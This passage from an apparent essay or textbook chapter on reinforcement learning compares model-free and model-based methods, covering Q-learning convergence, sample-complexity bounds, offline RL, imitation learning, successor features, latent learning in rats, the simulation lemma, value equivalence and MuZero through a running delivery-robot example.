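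Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must also shrink, slowly enough for the agent to correct early mistakes and fast enough for chance variation to average out. The trials must be endless because any finite number can mislead when effects are uncertain. Watkins and Dayan note that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions. In practice, designers stop the trials when the policy seems good enough.

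The condition applies to bad actions too. If the delivery robot's building had an open stairwell, the robot would have to drive into it again and again to satisfy the theorem's condition. This is a serious problem in the hostile world that Holland had in mind, and a faster learning rule would not solve it.

Even in a building where no action does harm, trying each of the 2,048,000 pairs of state and action once would take about 24 days at one action per second. The robot would probably need longer, because it often has to repeat pairs it has already tried as it drives across the building and sets several doors to reach the next untried one. With ten more doors, the 24 days would become 66 years.

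The task is easier than the figure of 204,800,000 suggests, because the robot doesn't need separate trials for each destination. Q-learning can learn about one policy while the agent follows another. When the robot moves from cell 35 to cell 45, it can use that move to update all 100 tables, with a reward of 1 in the table for cell 45 and 0 in the others. The robot doesn't have to try anything extra, even though it has 100 times as many numbers to learn as it would for a single destination.

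An agent can also learn more from each trial by remembering it. In their proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine each step of experience written on a card. They show that the current table is always the exact solution to an artificial world built from the cards, and that this world comes to match the real one as the deck grows. They then point out that an agent could keep its old cards and reuse them. With unlimited reuse, it would find the best actions for the recorded sample, just as if it had estimated the transition function from the cards and planned with that. Model-free and model-based learning therefore differ partly in how much the agent does with its records.

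### How many trials any method needs

Uncertain effects make learning much slower. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied how many trials a learner needs when it can request a sample of any action in any state. A real robot can't do this, since it has to travel to a state before trying anything there. Up to a constant factor, their answer was

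T = N · log(N/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

Here N is the number of pairs of state and action, ε is the largest error allowed in any value, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of trials. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the agent takes into account rewards ten times as far ahead, multiplies the number of trials by 1,000.

The worlds behind this result show why looking far ahead takes many trials. In each of them, the agent's first action takes it to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step while the agent stays there. It stays with probability p at each step, so the first action is worth γ/(1 − γp). When γ and p are both 0.99, this is about 49.7. If p is really 0.991, the value is about 52.4. The agent would need many trials to notice a difference of 0.001 in p, but that difference changes the value by 2.6. With γ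 and p at 0.9, the same difference in p changes the value by only 0.02.

The formula describes the hardest worlds of a given size. If the delivery robot's building were one of them, learning every value to within 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9 would take roughly 100,000 trials per pair, or about 200 billion in all, ignoring the constant and the logarithm. In the actual building every effect is certain, so one trial per pair is enough.

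Using a world model does not by itself reduce these numbers. The method that Azar and colleagues used to reach their bound is already model-based. It tries each pair the same number of times, records how often each next state follows, and computes the values from these frequencies. The lower bound applies to it as much as to any other method. If the model is a table of transition probabilities with a separate row for every pair, the agent has to fill in every row by trial, because nothing it learns in one row helps with another.

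Azar and colleagues published a fuller version in 2013. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) identify two gaps in its proof of the lower bound. The proof assumes that a learner can ignore information from other pairs about the pair it is estimating, although the pairs in these worlds share a hidden probability. It also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, which can fail if the learner uses earlier results to decide what to try next. The 2012 proof makes the same two assumptions.

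Zurek and Chen nevertheless prove the formula for learners that fix their sampling plan in advance and have to find a nearly optimal policy. They also cite a 2020 result that gives the same cubic dependence on 1/(1 − γ), with a smaller logarithm, for learners that adapt. They show that simply estimating the transitions and then planning matches their lower bound up to a constant.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) showed in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* that plain Q-learning can need more trials than the best methods by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The extra trials come from the maximum in the update. When several estimates are noisy, the largest is often too high, and Q-learning copies the excess into the entry for the previous action. The extra factor disappears when there is only one action to choose from, or when Q-learning is modified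 to reduce the noise in its updates. So the best methods without a model need about as many trials as the best methods with one, at least in the worst case, for a single mission and a table with no structure.

### Worlds with parts

Most real worlds do have structure. In the delivery robot's building, each switch works the same door whether the other doors are open or closed, and each move depends on at most one door. Suppose the robot knows these two facts and which doorway each door closes, but not where the walls are or which switch works which door. It can then learn the whole transition function from 524 trials by pressing once in each of the 100 cells, trying all four moves from each cell, and repeating the 24 moves that go through a doorway so that each is tried with the door open and with it closed. This is about one trial for every 3,900 entries in the table of values.

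The values have a more complicated structure than the model, which can treat each door separately. Whether pressing the switch for door 3 is worthwhile depends on the destination and on which other doors are open along each possible route.

In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) constructed a family of worlds in which the state consists of many variables, each depending on only one variable at the previous step. They proved that if a task lasts H steps, a model-based learner can find a nearly optimal policy after a number of attempts that grows only as a fixed power of H, while a model-free learner needs a number that grows roughly as 2ᴴ. For 30 steps, 2ᴴ is about a billion. With far fewer than 2ᴴ attempts, any model-free learner will, in at least one world in the family, have at least a one-in-three chance of ending up with a policy that falls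 short of the best by more than half the maximum reward.

The result depends on how the paper defines "model-free". Such a learner never uses the state directly, only the scores that a given set of candidate value functions or policies assign to the actions in that state. The restriction makes no difference with a complete table, because the learner can recover the state from the scores. But if the set of candidates is limited, the scores can omit information the learner needs. Sun and colleagues show that a richer set can remove this disadvantage.

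The model-based learner also gets substantial help. Its candidate models must include the true one, which is a stronger requirement than having the right value function among the candidates. In the paper's example, the learner is given in advance which variables affect which others. The delivery robot was likewise told that no switch works two doors. If a switch did, a model that ruled this out would be wrong however many trials the robot made.

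### Values for actions the agent has never tried

The main weakness in Holland's second "No" is that learned values can generalise. A neural network can take a description of the state and the action as input and output a value. Each update adjusts the network's weights to move this value closer to the new estimate. The same weights produce the values for every other state-action pair, so those values change too.

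If the robot has pressed the switch in cell 45 under 50 different arrangements of the other doors, and each press was worth about 0.81, a trained network will probably give a similar value under the remaining 1,998. It then evaluates an untried action without predicting that a door will open. This is a version of the direct prediction that Holland mentioned and set aside.

Learning by trial and error can work with very large numbers of states. In *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) used a form of Q-learning to train networks to play 49 Atari video games from screen images. The networks often played at or above the level of a professional games tester, even though no player could visit every possible screen.

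But the convergence guarantee no longer holds, since Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge to the right values when it uses something other than a table. A network estimates the value of an untried action from its resemblance to actions the agent has tried. The estimate can be wrong when that resemblance is misleading, and the network has no built-in way to detect this.

When the agent is free to act, it often corrects the network's overestimates of untried actions, because it chooses those actions, sees the disappointing results and lowers the estimates. These errors can even lead to useful exploration. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records can't test its estimates this way. Such learning is called offline, or batch, reinforcement learning, and it suits people who have plenty of records and good reasons not to let an untrained robot experiment.

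*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same records with the same algorithm. The only difference was that the first agent chose the actions, yet the second did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon began to prefer actions that the expert had never taken, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

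The maximum in the update is again partly responsible. For example, the delivery robot might learn from records in which it never presses the switch in cell 45, and the network might estimate the value of pressing it as 3, although no action in this building can be worth more than 1. The update for going south from cell 35 would still use 3 as the best available value and move the entry towards 2.7. The error would then spread to the actions that lead to cell 35. Training on these records can't correct the error, because they don't show what happens when the robot presses the switch.

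A table is safer than a network in this one respect. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that when Q-learning uses a table and a fixed set of records, it treats each untried action as though it ended the run and gave a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If the initial values are 0 and rewards are never negative, untried actions keep the lowest possible value, so the agent avoids them. In a network, every update to another state-action pair can change the value of an untried action.

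They addressed this by training a second network to learn which actions are likely in each state according to the records, and having the agent choose mainly among those. They proved that, in a finite world where effects are certain, the tabular version of this method does at least as well as the policy that produced the records, from any state the records contain. However, the agent rules out most untried actions, which are the ones Holland wanted it to be able to judge.

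An early comparison, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), tested several methods on Atari games, using records from a single policy for each game. Even the methods designed for fixed data did not outperform the policy that produced the data.

Later methods improved on this, mostly by lowering the values of unfamiliar actions or by never using those values, but more data has not removed the difficulty. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans, Mann and colleagues, 2025) tested existing offline methods on hard simulated tasks with up to 1,000 times as much data as usual. Many of the methods stopped improving well below the best possible performance. The researchers traced this mainly to the length of the tasks. Each value depends on an estimate of the next one, so errors accumulate along the chain. Techniques that shortened the chain helped considerably.

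### Policies that copy people

A robot can avoid estimating values by imitating people. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, usually by controlling the robot remotely, and a network learns to produce the action the person took in each situation. Many recent systems also take a written instruction as input, so one network can perform many tasks. Nobody programs the responses, and the robot doesn't have to try every action, so this approach falls outside Holland's first two options.

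Such a policy can sometimes do tasks that nobody demonstrated. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan, Khansari and colleagues (2021) trained a robot arm on demonstrations of about 100 tasks, then gave it 24 tasks for which it had seen no demonstrations. It succeeded 44 per cent of the time on average. This is far better than a table could do, since a table has no entries for a new task, but failing more than half the time would be unacceptable for a delivery robot.

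A robot handles unfamiliar objects better when its network has already learned from text and images on the web. Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) used such a network and succeeded in 62 per cent of trials with objects, backgrounds and surroundings that were not in its robot data, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor. The robot could apply skills it had practised to new objects, such as picking up something it had never handled, but the researchers reported that it did not learn new movements from the web data.

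More varied demonstrations help with unfamiliar places. In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence had a robot tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. As the number of training homes rose to about 100, the robot's performance approached that of a model trained on data from the test homes. The tasks were familiar kinds of housework, so the test measures how well the policy copes with new situations more than with new missions.

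These results strongly suggest that an agent can act sensibly in unfamiliar situations without an explicit simulator. A network this general may have learned something like a world model internally, and some theorists argue that any sufficiently general agent must have learned one. But a policy that only imitates doesn't estimate how well an action will turn out. It will learn its demonstrators' bad habits, and when two actions are plausible, it will favour the more common one even if the other is better.

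Trial and error can teach a robot which actions work better. In *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence let robots that had learned from demonstrations practise their tasks, while people stepped in to correct some mistakes. A separate network learned to estimate how well each attempt was going, and Physical Intelligence then trained the robots' policy to favour actions that raised this estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots then completed more than twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often. Because the demonstrations had already made the robots competent, the trials served to refine their policy.

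### When the mission changes

When the delivery robot's next errand is to cell 80, its storeroom table still sends it south to the switch for door 7, because every entry depends on both how the building works and which cell gives a reward. If the robot continues Q-learning with the new reward, it has to unlearn the old values as well as learn the new ones.

One solution is to learn a goal-conditioned value function Q(s, a, g), where g is the goal, so that a single network gives values for any destination. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan, Gregor and Silver, 2015) showed that such a network can generalise to goals it did not train on. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) added a way to learn from failures. If the robot sets out for the storeroom and ends up in cell 80, it records the run as a successful trip to cell 80. This reuses experience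 from one goal to learn about another, as when one move updates all 100 tables.

The goal has to be something the function can take as input. If the robot has learned to reach single cells, it can switch its goal from cell 36 to cell 80 immediately. But the function doesn't help with an errand like "visit cells 36 and 80 in either order, and stay out of the corridor between them while the cleaners are there". A planner with a floor plan could handle that errand by scoring its rollouts differently.

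Successor features take the combined number apart. Barreto, Dabney, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, built on an idea that Peter Dayan had published in 1993. The designer chooses some features of each step, such as "enters cell 1", "enters cell 2" and so on, and describes the mission by giving each feature a weight. For each action, the agent learns how much of each feature it can expect in future, discounted in the usual way, if it then follows a given policy. The action value is the sum of these expected amounts multiplied by their weights:

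Q(s, a) = ψ₁(s, a) · w₁ + ψ₂(s, a) · w₂ + …

Suppose the robot is in cell 35, with door 7 closed, and is following its policy for the storeroom. If it goes south, it enters cell 45 with its first action, returns to cell 35 with its third and enters cell 36 with its fourth. The expected amounts are 1 for cell 45, 0.9² = 0.81 for cell 35, 0.9³ = 0.729 for cell 36 and 0 for all the others. If the weight for cell 36 is 1 and the other weights are 0, the value is 0.729, as before. If the weight for cell 45 then changes to −0.2 because someone has just mopped the floor there, the robot can calculate, without another trial, that its route is worth 0.729 − 0.2 = 0.529.

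But the expected amounts apply to only one policy. The storeroom policy never goes near cell 80, so its amount for cell 80 is 0, and the robot can't use that to work out how to get there. Barreto and colleagues therefore had the agent store successor features for several policies and, in each state, choose the action with the highest value under any of them. If the stored estimates are accurate, the resulting policy does at least as well on the new mission as the best stored policy. It may still be far from the best possible, especially if none of the old missions took the robot near cell 80.

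Successor features also go out of date when the building changes. If an electrician rewires door 7's switch, all the stored amounts that depend on going through door 7 become wrong, and the robot has to relearn them.

### What rats learn before there is a reward

Psychologists argued about a similar question long before anyone built a learning robot. Many behaviourists held that an animal learns a route because a reward strengthens the movements that led to the reward. Edward Tolman thought that rats also learn the layout of a maze, whether or not it contains a reward.

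Tolman and Honzik (1930) tested this in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats*, developing a design that Hugh Blodgett had used the year before. Hungry rats ran through a maze with 14 junctions, and the experimenters counted an error each time a rat entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end every day. A second group never did, and the experimenters took these rats out when they reached the end. A third group found food only from the eleventh day onwards.

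The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never found any improved only a little. The third group performed like the unfed rats for ten days. On the twelfth day, after a single rewarded run, their errors fell sharply to about the level of the rats that always found food. Psychologists call this latent learning. During the ten days without food, the rats had learned something about the maze but did not show it until they had a use for it.

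The Q-learning update from the delivery robot's errand could not produce this result. During the ten days without reward, all its entries would stay at 0. The first meal would change the value of the last choice in the maze, and each later rewarded run would spread the effect back by one choice, so the value at the first of the 14 junctions would not change until the 14th rewarded run.

The experiment doesn't show that rats plan by simulation, because several other mechanisms could produce the same sudden improvement. A learner that stored its earlier runs could replay them after the first meal and spread the new value through the whole maze before the next day. A rat using successor features could have learned which places follow which, then attached a value to the end of the maze. Some versions of Q-learning update many past steps at once, although they would credit the route the rat took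 on the eleventh day, including its wrong turns. Leaving the maze may also have been rewarding during the first ten days, which could explain why the unfed rats improved at all. The sudden improvement does rule out that the rats learned only by updating the value of their latest choice.

### Missions that suit trial and error

Trial and error works best for missions that stay the same for a long time and in which mistakes have minor consequences. If the delivery robot only goes to the storeroom, and the other 11 doors stay open, it needs to track only its cell and whether door 7 is open. Its table has 100 × 2 × 5 = 1,000 entries, and at one action per second it could try 1,000 actions in under 17 minutes. Writing a planner for this errand would probably take longer than letting the robot learn it.

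A simulator lets a system make mistakes safely even when the real task is dangerous. The driving planner *CaRL*, for example, could crash during training without hurting anybody. The simulator is a world model, but the designer uses it only for training, and the finished planner can react without running it. This suits vehicles and machines that have to respond within milliseconds. However, someone must first build a simulator good enough that what the planner learns in it also works on a real road.

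Trial and error is also useful when the best behaviour is easier to recognise than to explain. Engineers may be unable to write an accurate model of how a towel folds, but they can see whether a robot has folded one, and a policy that starts from demonstrations can improve with that feedback. The practice is worthwhile if the robot has to fold towels all year, but if its owner asks for something different every hour, much of what it learned from one task may not help with the next.

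## Deciding what the model must predict and how accurately

The builder's remaining choice is to have the delivery robot learn a world model. In Holland's third option, the agent learns "enough" to predict what its actions will do. Holland doesn't quantify "enough", but he says an agent has to simulate "whatever affects the mission", which means the aspects of its body that affect the world, and the aspects of the world that affect its body, in ways that matter to the mission.

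He reasons that an agent can act on the world only through its body, and that the world can affect the mission only by affecting the body. The second claim suits an animal, which has to stay alive to reproduce, but not the pile-making robots, whose success depends on where the pucks end up, whatever happens to the robots. Requiring the model to predict "whatever affects the mission" is broad enough to cover both cases.

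### A model made of local effects

The delivery robot's full transition table has 2,048,000 rows, one for each combination of state and action. The robot can store the same information in far less space because each part of the state depends on only a few other variables.

The robot's next cell depends on its current cell, its action, and whether any door in its way is open. That takes at most 100 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 entries. Each door's next state depends on whether it is open now and whether the robot is pressing its switch. That takes four entries per door, or 48 for all 12. The whole model has at most 1,048 entries. AI researchers call a model split up this way "factored".

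To predict the result of pressing in cell 45 with door 7 closed, the robot looks up 13 entries. One gives its next cell, which is still cell 45. Another gives door 7 as open, and the other 11 give the remaining doors as unchanged. The robot can make such predictions for door arrangements it has never encountered, whatever its destination. Ten more doors would add only 40 entries to the model but make every table of action values 1,024 times as large.

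A factored model can also handle chance. If the switches stick one time in ten, the model needs the same number of entries, but they hold probabilities. However, the model then treats each failure as independent. After a power cut, the robot would press one switch without success and still predict a 90% chance that the next would work. The builder could correct this by adding a variable for the power supply.

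### The cost of finding out which variables matter

The count of 1,048 assumes the robot already knows which variables affect which others. For example, the robot can't use the 48 door entries until it knows which cell holds each door's switch.

The robot can learn this from experience, but the number of trials depends on what else it knows. The earlier figure of 524 trials was based on several assumptions, including that the robot knows which doorway each door closes. If it doesn't, it can find out by trying all 400 moves under four arrangements of the doors, chosen so that each door has its own pattern, such as open, closed, closed, open. If a move succeeds in the arrangements where door 7 is open and fails in those where it is closed, the move must go through door 7. A move that always succeeds has no door in its way, and one that always fails runs into a wall. Together with one press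 in each cell, this takes 1,700 trials, not counting travel, if someone places the robot wherever it needs to be.

If any combination of doors might affect any action, the robot has to try every action in every state, which brings the number of trials back to 2,048,000. Most of the saving therefore comes from knowing that few variables matter at a time.

The choice of variables also determines how far each observation generalises. *Learning in Worlds with Objects* (Kaelbling, Oates and colleagues, 2001) compares ways of describing blocks on a table. An agent that numbers the arrangements might learn that arrangement 5434 leads to arrangement 10334, but it can't apply this to any other arrangement. If it uses true-or-false statements such as "block 2 is plastic", it can generalise across all the states in which a statement is true. If it describes objects and the relations between them, a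 single rule can cover every block. The delivery robot could likewise replace its 48 door entries with four that apply to any door and its switch.

Kaelbling and colleagues considered a model of how the world works the most general thing an agent can learn, because it may be useful for other tasks. But they thought a complete model of a very complex world would be too large to represent, so the agent would have to learn only the parts relevant to its goals. This is close to Holland's criterion, although they based it on the agent's limited capacity.

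### When a model is simpler than the values

The robot's model is much smaller than its tables of values. A neural network might store the values more compactly than a table does, but this is provably difficult in some worlds. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a world whose state is a single number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step, the digits move one place to the left and the leading digit drops off. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the leading digit is 1. It can leave the digits alone or, for a small penalty, flip one that will reach the front about H steps later. H is the "effective horizon", 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter much. The best policy is to flip that digit whenever it is 0.

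For each action, a graph of the next state against the present state has at most three straight pieces. The best policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, because the digit that determines the best action keeps alternating as the state rises from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, H is 20 and the policy has about two million pieces. Dong and colleagues proved that even a policy that earns 92 per cent of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H, so a network with a fixed number of layers would have to be enormous to represent it.

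This result depends on how the network receives the state. If it received the binary digits as separate inputs, the policy would have to check only one of them.

The researchers also generated worlds at random, with a horizon of ten steps and at most four pieces in the transition function. In 8.6 per cent of 1,000 such worlds, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7 per cent had policies with more than 1,000 pieces. In one of these worlds, Q-learning with a network of 16,384 hidden units was still well short of the best policy after a million runs. Looking three steps ahead with a learned model, and using a learned value function beyond that, came close to the best possible reward.

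In the constructed world, each step of lookahead halves the number of pieces that the stored value function needs, but doubles the number of action sequences that an exhaustive planner must check. Using the model therefore saves storage but requires more computation for each decision.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives a different kind of example, in which the next state is easier to compute than the value. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips two bits of the agent's choice, and the agent receives a reward only when every bit is 0. The next state is easy to predict because a bit changes only if the action names it. The value is harder because the agent can reach the all-zero state only if the number of 1s is even, and checking this requires every bit. If a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has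 a fixed number of layers and its number of gates grows only as a fixed power of n, it can compute the transition function but not the best action values. The paper proves the same for a broader family of worlds in which the value depends on how many bits are still wrong.

This result depends on the number of layers being fixed. A deeper circuit can check whether the number of 1s is even by going through the bits one at a time, using only a few gates per bit. Units in neural networks add up their inputs, so a network can do this check in a few layers. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the values in these worlds are hard for neural networks.

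Zhu and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 units to reproduce the next state, the reward and the action values in five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The relative error was consistently much larger for the action values. However, a simulated body moves very little in one time step, so a network that copied the present state would already predict the next one with little error. In addition, the action values were estimates from another learning algorithm, because nobody knows the exact ones.

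Dong and colleagues pointed out that the model may also be harder to represent than the action values if part of the state is complicated but has no effect on reward. A robot that drives past a window would need an elaborate model to predict the traffic outside, but its action values would not have to depend on the traffic. They also acknowledged that they had found no realistic task whose action values a large enough network could not represent.

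*Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) gives theoretical support for using networks, by constructing ones that approximate action values without the exponential growth that often comes with more state variables. This is compatible with Dong and colleagues' result, where there is one state variable and the growth comes from the horizon. A builder therefore can't assume that a model will always be simpler than the values, and has to consider how much of what the robot senses is irrelevant to its missions.

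### From errors in the model to errors in value

A learned model is rarely exact, so the builder needs to know how much harm its errors can do. In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published a result, now known as the simulation lemma, that bounds the error in a policy's predicted value in terms of the error in the model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the usual proof and then a tighter bound.

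Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and suppose the model has the right rewards but slightly wrong probabilities. The model's error in a state is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of every next state. Let ε be the largest such error in any state. Let V be a given policy's real value and V̂ its value according to the model, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state.

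Each value is an immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] · V(s′) + γ · Σ P̂(s′) · [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The term with P − P̂ is the error from mispredicting the next step. All the values in it lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). We can subtract the midpoint of this range from each of them without changing the sum, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. No value is then further from zero than 1/(2(1 − γ)), so this term is at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). The term with V − V̂ carries back errors from later steps. It is a discounted average of differences that are never larger than D, so it is at most γD. Therefore

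D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD

and moving γD to the left gives

D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)²)

With a discount factor of 0.95 and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 0.95 × 0.01/(2 × 0.05²) = 1.9, on a scale from 0 to 20. So misplacing half a percentage point of probability at each step can change a policy's predicted value by nearly a tenth of the scale.

This bound is slightly too pessimistic. The proof counts a full new error at every step, even for probability that the model has already misplaced. Lobel and Parr kept track of how much probability the real and predicted futures still have in common, and obtained

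D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

For the same numbers, this gives a bound of 1.74. No smaller bound is possible, because the error reaches 1.74 in the following case. In the real world, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at each step, so the value is 20. In the model, the agent has a 0.005 probability at each step of moving to a state with no reward, which lowers the predicted value to 18.26, an error of 1.74.

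The difference between the bounds increases with the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, values go up to 100, the older bound is 49.5, and the newer one is about 33. If ε rises to 0.03, the older bound is 148.5, which is useless because no error can exceed 100, while the newer one is about 60. Even with the newer bound, a small error per step can ruin a prediction that depends on rewards far in the future.

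Errors in the rewards do less harm than errors in the transitions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound on the error in the value that grows in proportion to the effective horizon for reward errors, but with the square of the horizon for transition errors. If every reward is wrong by 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.95, the value changes by at most 0.2.

If the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most D, an agent that plans in the model may choose a policy that is worse than the best one by up to 2D. The loss reaches 2D when the model overestimates the chosen policy by D and underestimates the best policy by D. In the example, 2D is about 3.5 out of 20.

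The model also needs to be more accurate when the alternatives are closer in value. Because the delivery robot's total reward is at most 1, the same reasoning bounds the error in each value by ε/(2(1 − γ)), or 5ε with a discount factor of 0.9. On the storeroom errand, going south from cell 35 is worth 0.729 and the next-best actions are worth 0.656. The robot will choose correctly if every value is off by less than half the difference, about 0.036. Any ε below about 0.007 guarantees this. A less accurate model may still lead to the right choice, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it.

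### Why the location of an error matters

The lemma uses the largest error in any state. Suppose the robot's model wrongly predicts that pressing the switch for door 7 leaves the door closed, and its other 1,047 entries are correct. ε still has its maximum value of 2, because the model gives all the probability to the wrong next state for that entry. When the robot plans with this model, it finds no route to the storeroom. The same mistake about a door at the far end of the building would also make ε equal to 2, but would not affect this errand.

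*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also gives a version of the lemma with two sources of error, the model's error under the policy that collected the data and how far the policy under evaluation departs from that policy. This version is closer to practice, where developers usually measure a model's average error on its data. It also shows why a low average error is weak evidence that the model will predict untried actions accurately, since a policy that uses them departs from the one that collected the data.

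Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, listed what a simulator might be required to match, from the most demanding requirement to the least:

1. The probabilities of whole sequences of states and actions, under every policy.
2. The probabilities of the next state, in the situations that relevant policies reach.
3. The value of every relevant policy.
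4. The value of the best policy.

Matching only the best value is too weak a requirement, because two worlds can have the same best value and completely different best policies. The model could correctly predict how well the robot can do without helping the robot do that well. Matching whole sequences is too strict, because if a television in the background shows static, the model would have to reproduce the statistics of the static. A model that leaves out the television still gives the right value for every policy, as long as the static doesn't affect the mission.

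Dann and colleagues therefore aimed to match the values of policies. They described model learning as a game in which an opponent looks for the policy whose value the model gets most wrong, and the learner tries to reduce that error. In simulated control tasks, their method reduced prediction errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. For practical use, they recommended predicting the next state and weighting errors more heavily in places that relevant policies visit.

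### Value equivalence

Leaving out the television is an example of a more general idea, which is to judge a model only by the calculations the agent will do with it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The calculations use a policy and a function that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of its value. From any state, the agent can use the model to calculate the expected reward for the next step under that policy, plus the discounted average of the function at the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result from every state for every pairing of a policy with a function.

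For example, suppose a slippery floor sends the delivery robot to cell 12 or cell 14 with equal probability, and both cells have a value of 0.6 for its current errand. A model that always predicts cell 12 has an ε of 1, which is a large error in the simulation lemma. But it correctly predicts an average next value of 0.6. That prediction becomes wrong when the robot gets an errand to cell 14, because the two cells then have different values.

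Each additional policy or function can rule out some models that were equivalent before. Grimm and colleagues proved that if the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model of the environment remains. To narrow the models down to this one, the delivery robot would need only five policies, each of which always takes the same action, because any other policy combines these actions in different states. But in general, the agent needs as many independent functions as there are states.

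The researchers tested the idea on small tasks, including moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They collected data from random actions and learned models of limited capacity, either by the conventional method of making the recorded transitions as probable as possible or by aiming for value equivalence. The value-equivalent models usually led to better policies, especially when capacity was tight, because the conventional models had to spread their capacity over everything in the data.

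A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), required only that the model give the right long-run value for each policy. Many different models can meet this requirement, even when it covers every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also best in the real environment. The models can predict anything about irrelevant features. For example, the delivery robot's model could predict that the walls change colour at every step, and its plans would be just as good.

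### MuZero

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, showed that a model can work well without predicting what the agent will see. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games, planning its moves with a learned model instead of the rules.

MuZero uses three networks. The first converts the current board or recent screens into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and a policy, meaning a probability for each action. By applying the second network repeatedly, MuZero can follow a long line of play without producing a picture of the board. The networks are trained to predict reward, value and policy accurately, and the hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board.

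In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues interpret this as an approximate form of value equivalence. Of the five similar methods they compare, only MuZero's training covers both many policies and many functions, which they suggest may explain its stronger results. *Proper Value Equivalence* showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces an upper limit on the model's error in the values of policies. A change based on this analysis gave a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

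### A model for one mission or for many

If the delivery robot only ever goes from cell 35 or 45 to the storeroom, its model needs only six entries. They cover going south from cell 35, going north from cell 45, pressing in cell 45 with door 7 open or closed, and going east from cell 35 with the door open or closed. But this model doesn't help if the robot is then asked to go to cell 80. The complete model needs only 1,042 more entries, so leaving them out isn't worthwhile. Predicting less is much more worthwhile when the alternative is to predict every pixel from a camera.

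A value-equivalent model can fail on a new task in a way that is harder to notice, because it still produces predictions. Kaelbling and colleagues' blocks tasks include picking up a green block and making a loud crash by building a high tower and knocking it over. A model learned for the first task could be wrong about which towers fall over and still give correct values for that task. The definition of value equivalence allows this, but how often it happens in practice depends on how much information the model retains that the first task doesn't need.

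Even with the mission unchanged, MuZero's model is less general than its success might suggest. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports that trained models were poor at evaluating policies other than the ones that had produced their training data, which limited how much planning could improve the policy. MuZero avoids much of this problem because its search favours actions to which its learned policy assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those. This works well in play, but the model is still least accurate for the unfamiliar actions that Holland wanted a model to predict.

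Predicting images keeps information that the present mission doesn't need. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, which takes this approach. Dreamer also practises with compact hidden states, but its training requires them to contain enough information to reconstruct the image as well as predict the reward. When the researchers removed different parts of the training signal, performance depended mostly on reconstructing the images, and less on predicting rewards and values. Rewards are often rare, but the model can learn from every image, so the extra predictions can help with the present mission too, although they use capacity on details that may never matter.

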